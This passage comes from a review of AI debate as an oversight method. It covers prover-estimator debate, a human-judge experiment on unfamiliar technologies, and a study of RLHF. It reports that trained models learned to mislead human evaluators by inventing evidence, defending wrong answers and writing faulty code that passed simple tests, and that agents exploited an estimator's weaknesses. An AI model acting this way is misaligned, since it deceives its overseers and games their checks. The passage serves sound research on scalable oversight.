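Obfuscated arguments arise only when the space of possible arguments is too large for even the debaters to search. Barnes and Christiano explain that debate remains safe when the whole argument is short enough for the debaters to write out and check. A short story meets that condition by design, so the 2023 experiment was very unlikely to run into the problem, however skilled its dishonest debaters were.

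### Letting the honest side be uncertain

The main theoretical reply is to stop requiring the honest side to locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs. One, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. A debate runs like this:

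1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to those claims, including how they depend on each other.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that claim down in turn, and earns points if the new estimates show that the old one was wrong in the direction the prover named.
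5. At the last level, a person judges a small claim directly, and that judgment replaces the estimates.

In the RSA example, the estimator can say that each of the two claims may well be false and that they can't both be true. The honest debater knew only this in the original debate, and it wasn't enough to win. Now the prover has to show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so any attempt is a guess that gains nothing on average.

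Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can compete with a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing. The computing required grows very steeply with the number of claims in each round, so a prover can list only a few at a time. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for every verdict, which is enough for training a model but less reassuring to someone relying on one answer.

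The drawback is that some honest arguments lose. An honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most *ρε*, where a low *ρ* means a stable argument.

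Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, in a case where two thirds of them did. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so *ρ* is 4 regardless of the number of studies. If each study has a 2% chance of being wrong, the claim about the majority has at most an 8% chance of being false.

When every step in a chain must hold, *ρ* equals the number of steps. With 40 steps and a 2% doubt about each, the conclusion could have up to an 80% chance of failing. The method's advantage comes from *ρ* being much smaller than the number of claims, so for such a chain its training signal is no better than that from challenging steps at random.

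The remedy therefore suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, as in much of empirical science. It does little for long deductions in which one mistake invalidates the whole argument. Such deductions are the hardest for a judge with a reasoning gap to follow. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters write proofs that software can check.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects by redefining stability.

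No experiment with people appears to have tested the method. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested it with learning agents, which settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. An ideal player might do well under these rules, but training didn't lead the agents to play that way. A human trial would face another difficulty, because the theorem assumes that the person's final judgments are correct. In the physics debates, judges had to be right about claims on which the debaters' probabilities differed by only a few points.

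### People judging unfamiliar technologies

The largest recent experiment with human judges is the study of little-known technologies that Carro and colleagues published in October 2026. The participants were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a research recruitment site. Each participant first chose which of two statements they thought was true and rated their confidence, then read or took part in one session, then chose again. The designers divided participants who began with a false general belief roughly evenly among the groups.

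The table gives the percentage of right answers at each stage.

| What participants did | Before | After reading the debate or questioning the consultant | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3 | 48.8 | – |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6 | 58.4 | – |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
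| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

Only the 16-point gain in the top row is statistically significant (p = 0.028, after correcting for the number of tests). Carro and colleagues conclude that debate, but not consultancy, helps people correct their judgments.

That conclusion is reasonable but fragile. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people and the consultancy group had 80, so the gain is only 15 more right answers. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Debate led by about 9 points on final scores alone, with a margin of error of about 15. The other groups that read debates also improved, by 4 to 11 points, which makes a real benefit more likely even though none of those gains was significant alone.

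Combining judges' votes improved accuracy more than letting them discuss the debate afterward, which added almost nothing. When Carro and colleagues treated group members as voting independently after the debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and to 65.3% when more confident members' votes had more weight. Accuracy was also higher for confident people who had read the debate on their own or before a group discussion, at 74.0% for those who were at least 75% confident and 61.3% overall.

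Even so, these scores are far below the 84% and 88% that human judges reached when debaters could quote from a hidden story. Carro's debaters had no source text to quote, and many of the judges started with a false belief.

The experiment provides little evidence about following long arguments, because each side had three short turns and a whole debate ran to about 600 words at most. Judges had to decide, for example, whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Their main obstacle was not knowing the field. A judge who knew that Concorde had carried paying passengers would have had little trouble with this question. Learning that fact would have helped the others more than an hour of careful reasoning.

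The AI judges had the opposite problem. Without any instructions about what to believe, most of them already knew the answers.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, are significant. The researchers also instructed models to hold false beliefs, to imitate people who have them. Under these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. It is hard to tell whether a model that sticks to an assigned belief has failed to follow the debate or is just obeying its instructions.

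The study's title contrasts people with weaker AI models, but the people started with near-chance accuracy, while the models mostly started above 84%. The people had much more to learn from debate, so the contrast may be due more to what the judges knew than to how well they reasoned.

### Checking answers without an opponent

An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing a judge who has all the material but can't work through it. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether each of a model's answers was correct. One task used questions about QuALITY stories and the other used programming problems. The evaluators could see the story or the code, but nobody argued against the answer.

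The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs. On the stories, the trained models learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to defend wrong answers with consistent arguments. On the programming problems, they wrote faulty code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' simple tests.

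Evaluators had only a few minutes to read a long story, so on that task they mostly lacked reading time, as the judges in the timed debate studies did. The programs were much shorter, so evaluators could often read all of one and still not see what it would do with an unusual input. The 18-point rise on programs is therefore better evidence of a reasoning gap than the larger rise on stories.

An opponent might have helped with both. In the code debates that Elasky and colleagues ran with model judges, a critic who named a failing input gave the judge one small thing to check. A human evaluator could run that input and see the result, which is roughly the programming equivalent of checking a verified quote. But this only works if the critic can find such an input. If neither side can trigger the error, the evaluator would be in the same position as the physics judges.

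Other studies of people checking technical work also had no opposing debater. Zhang and colleagues cite 2022 research in which critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. They also cite a 2024 project that trained a model to write solutions a weaker model could check, which made the solutions easier for people short on time to check too. In a 2024 study of fact-checking, however, explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.
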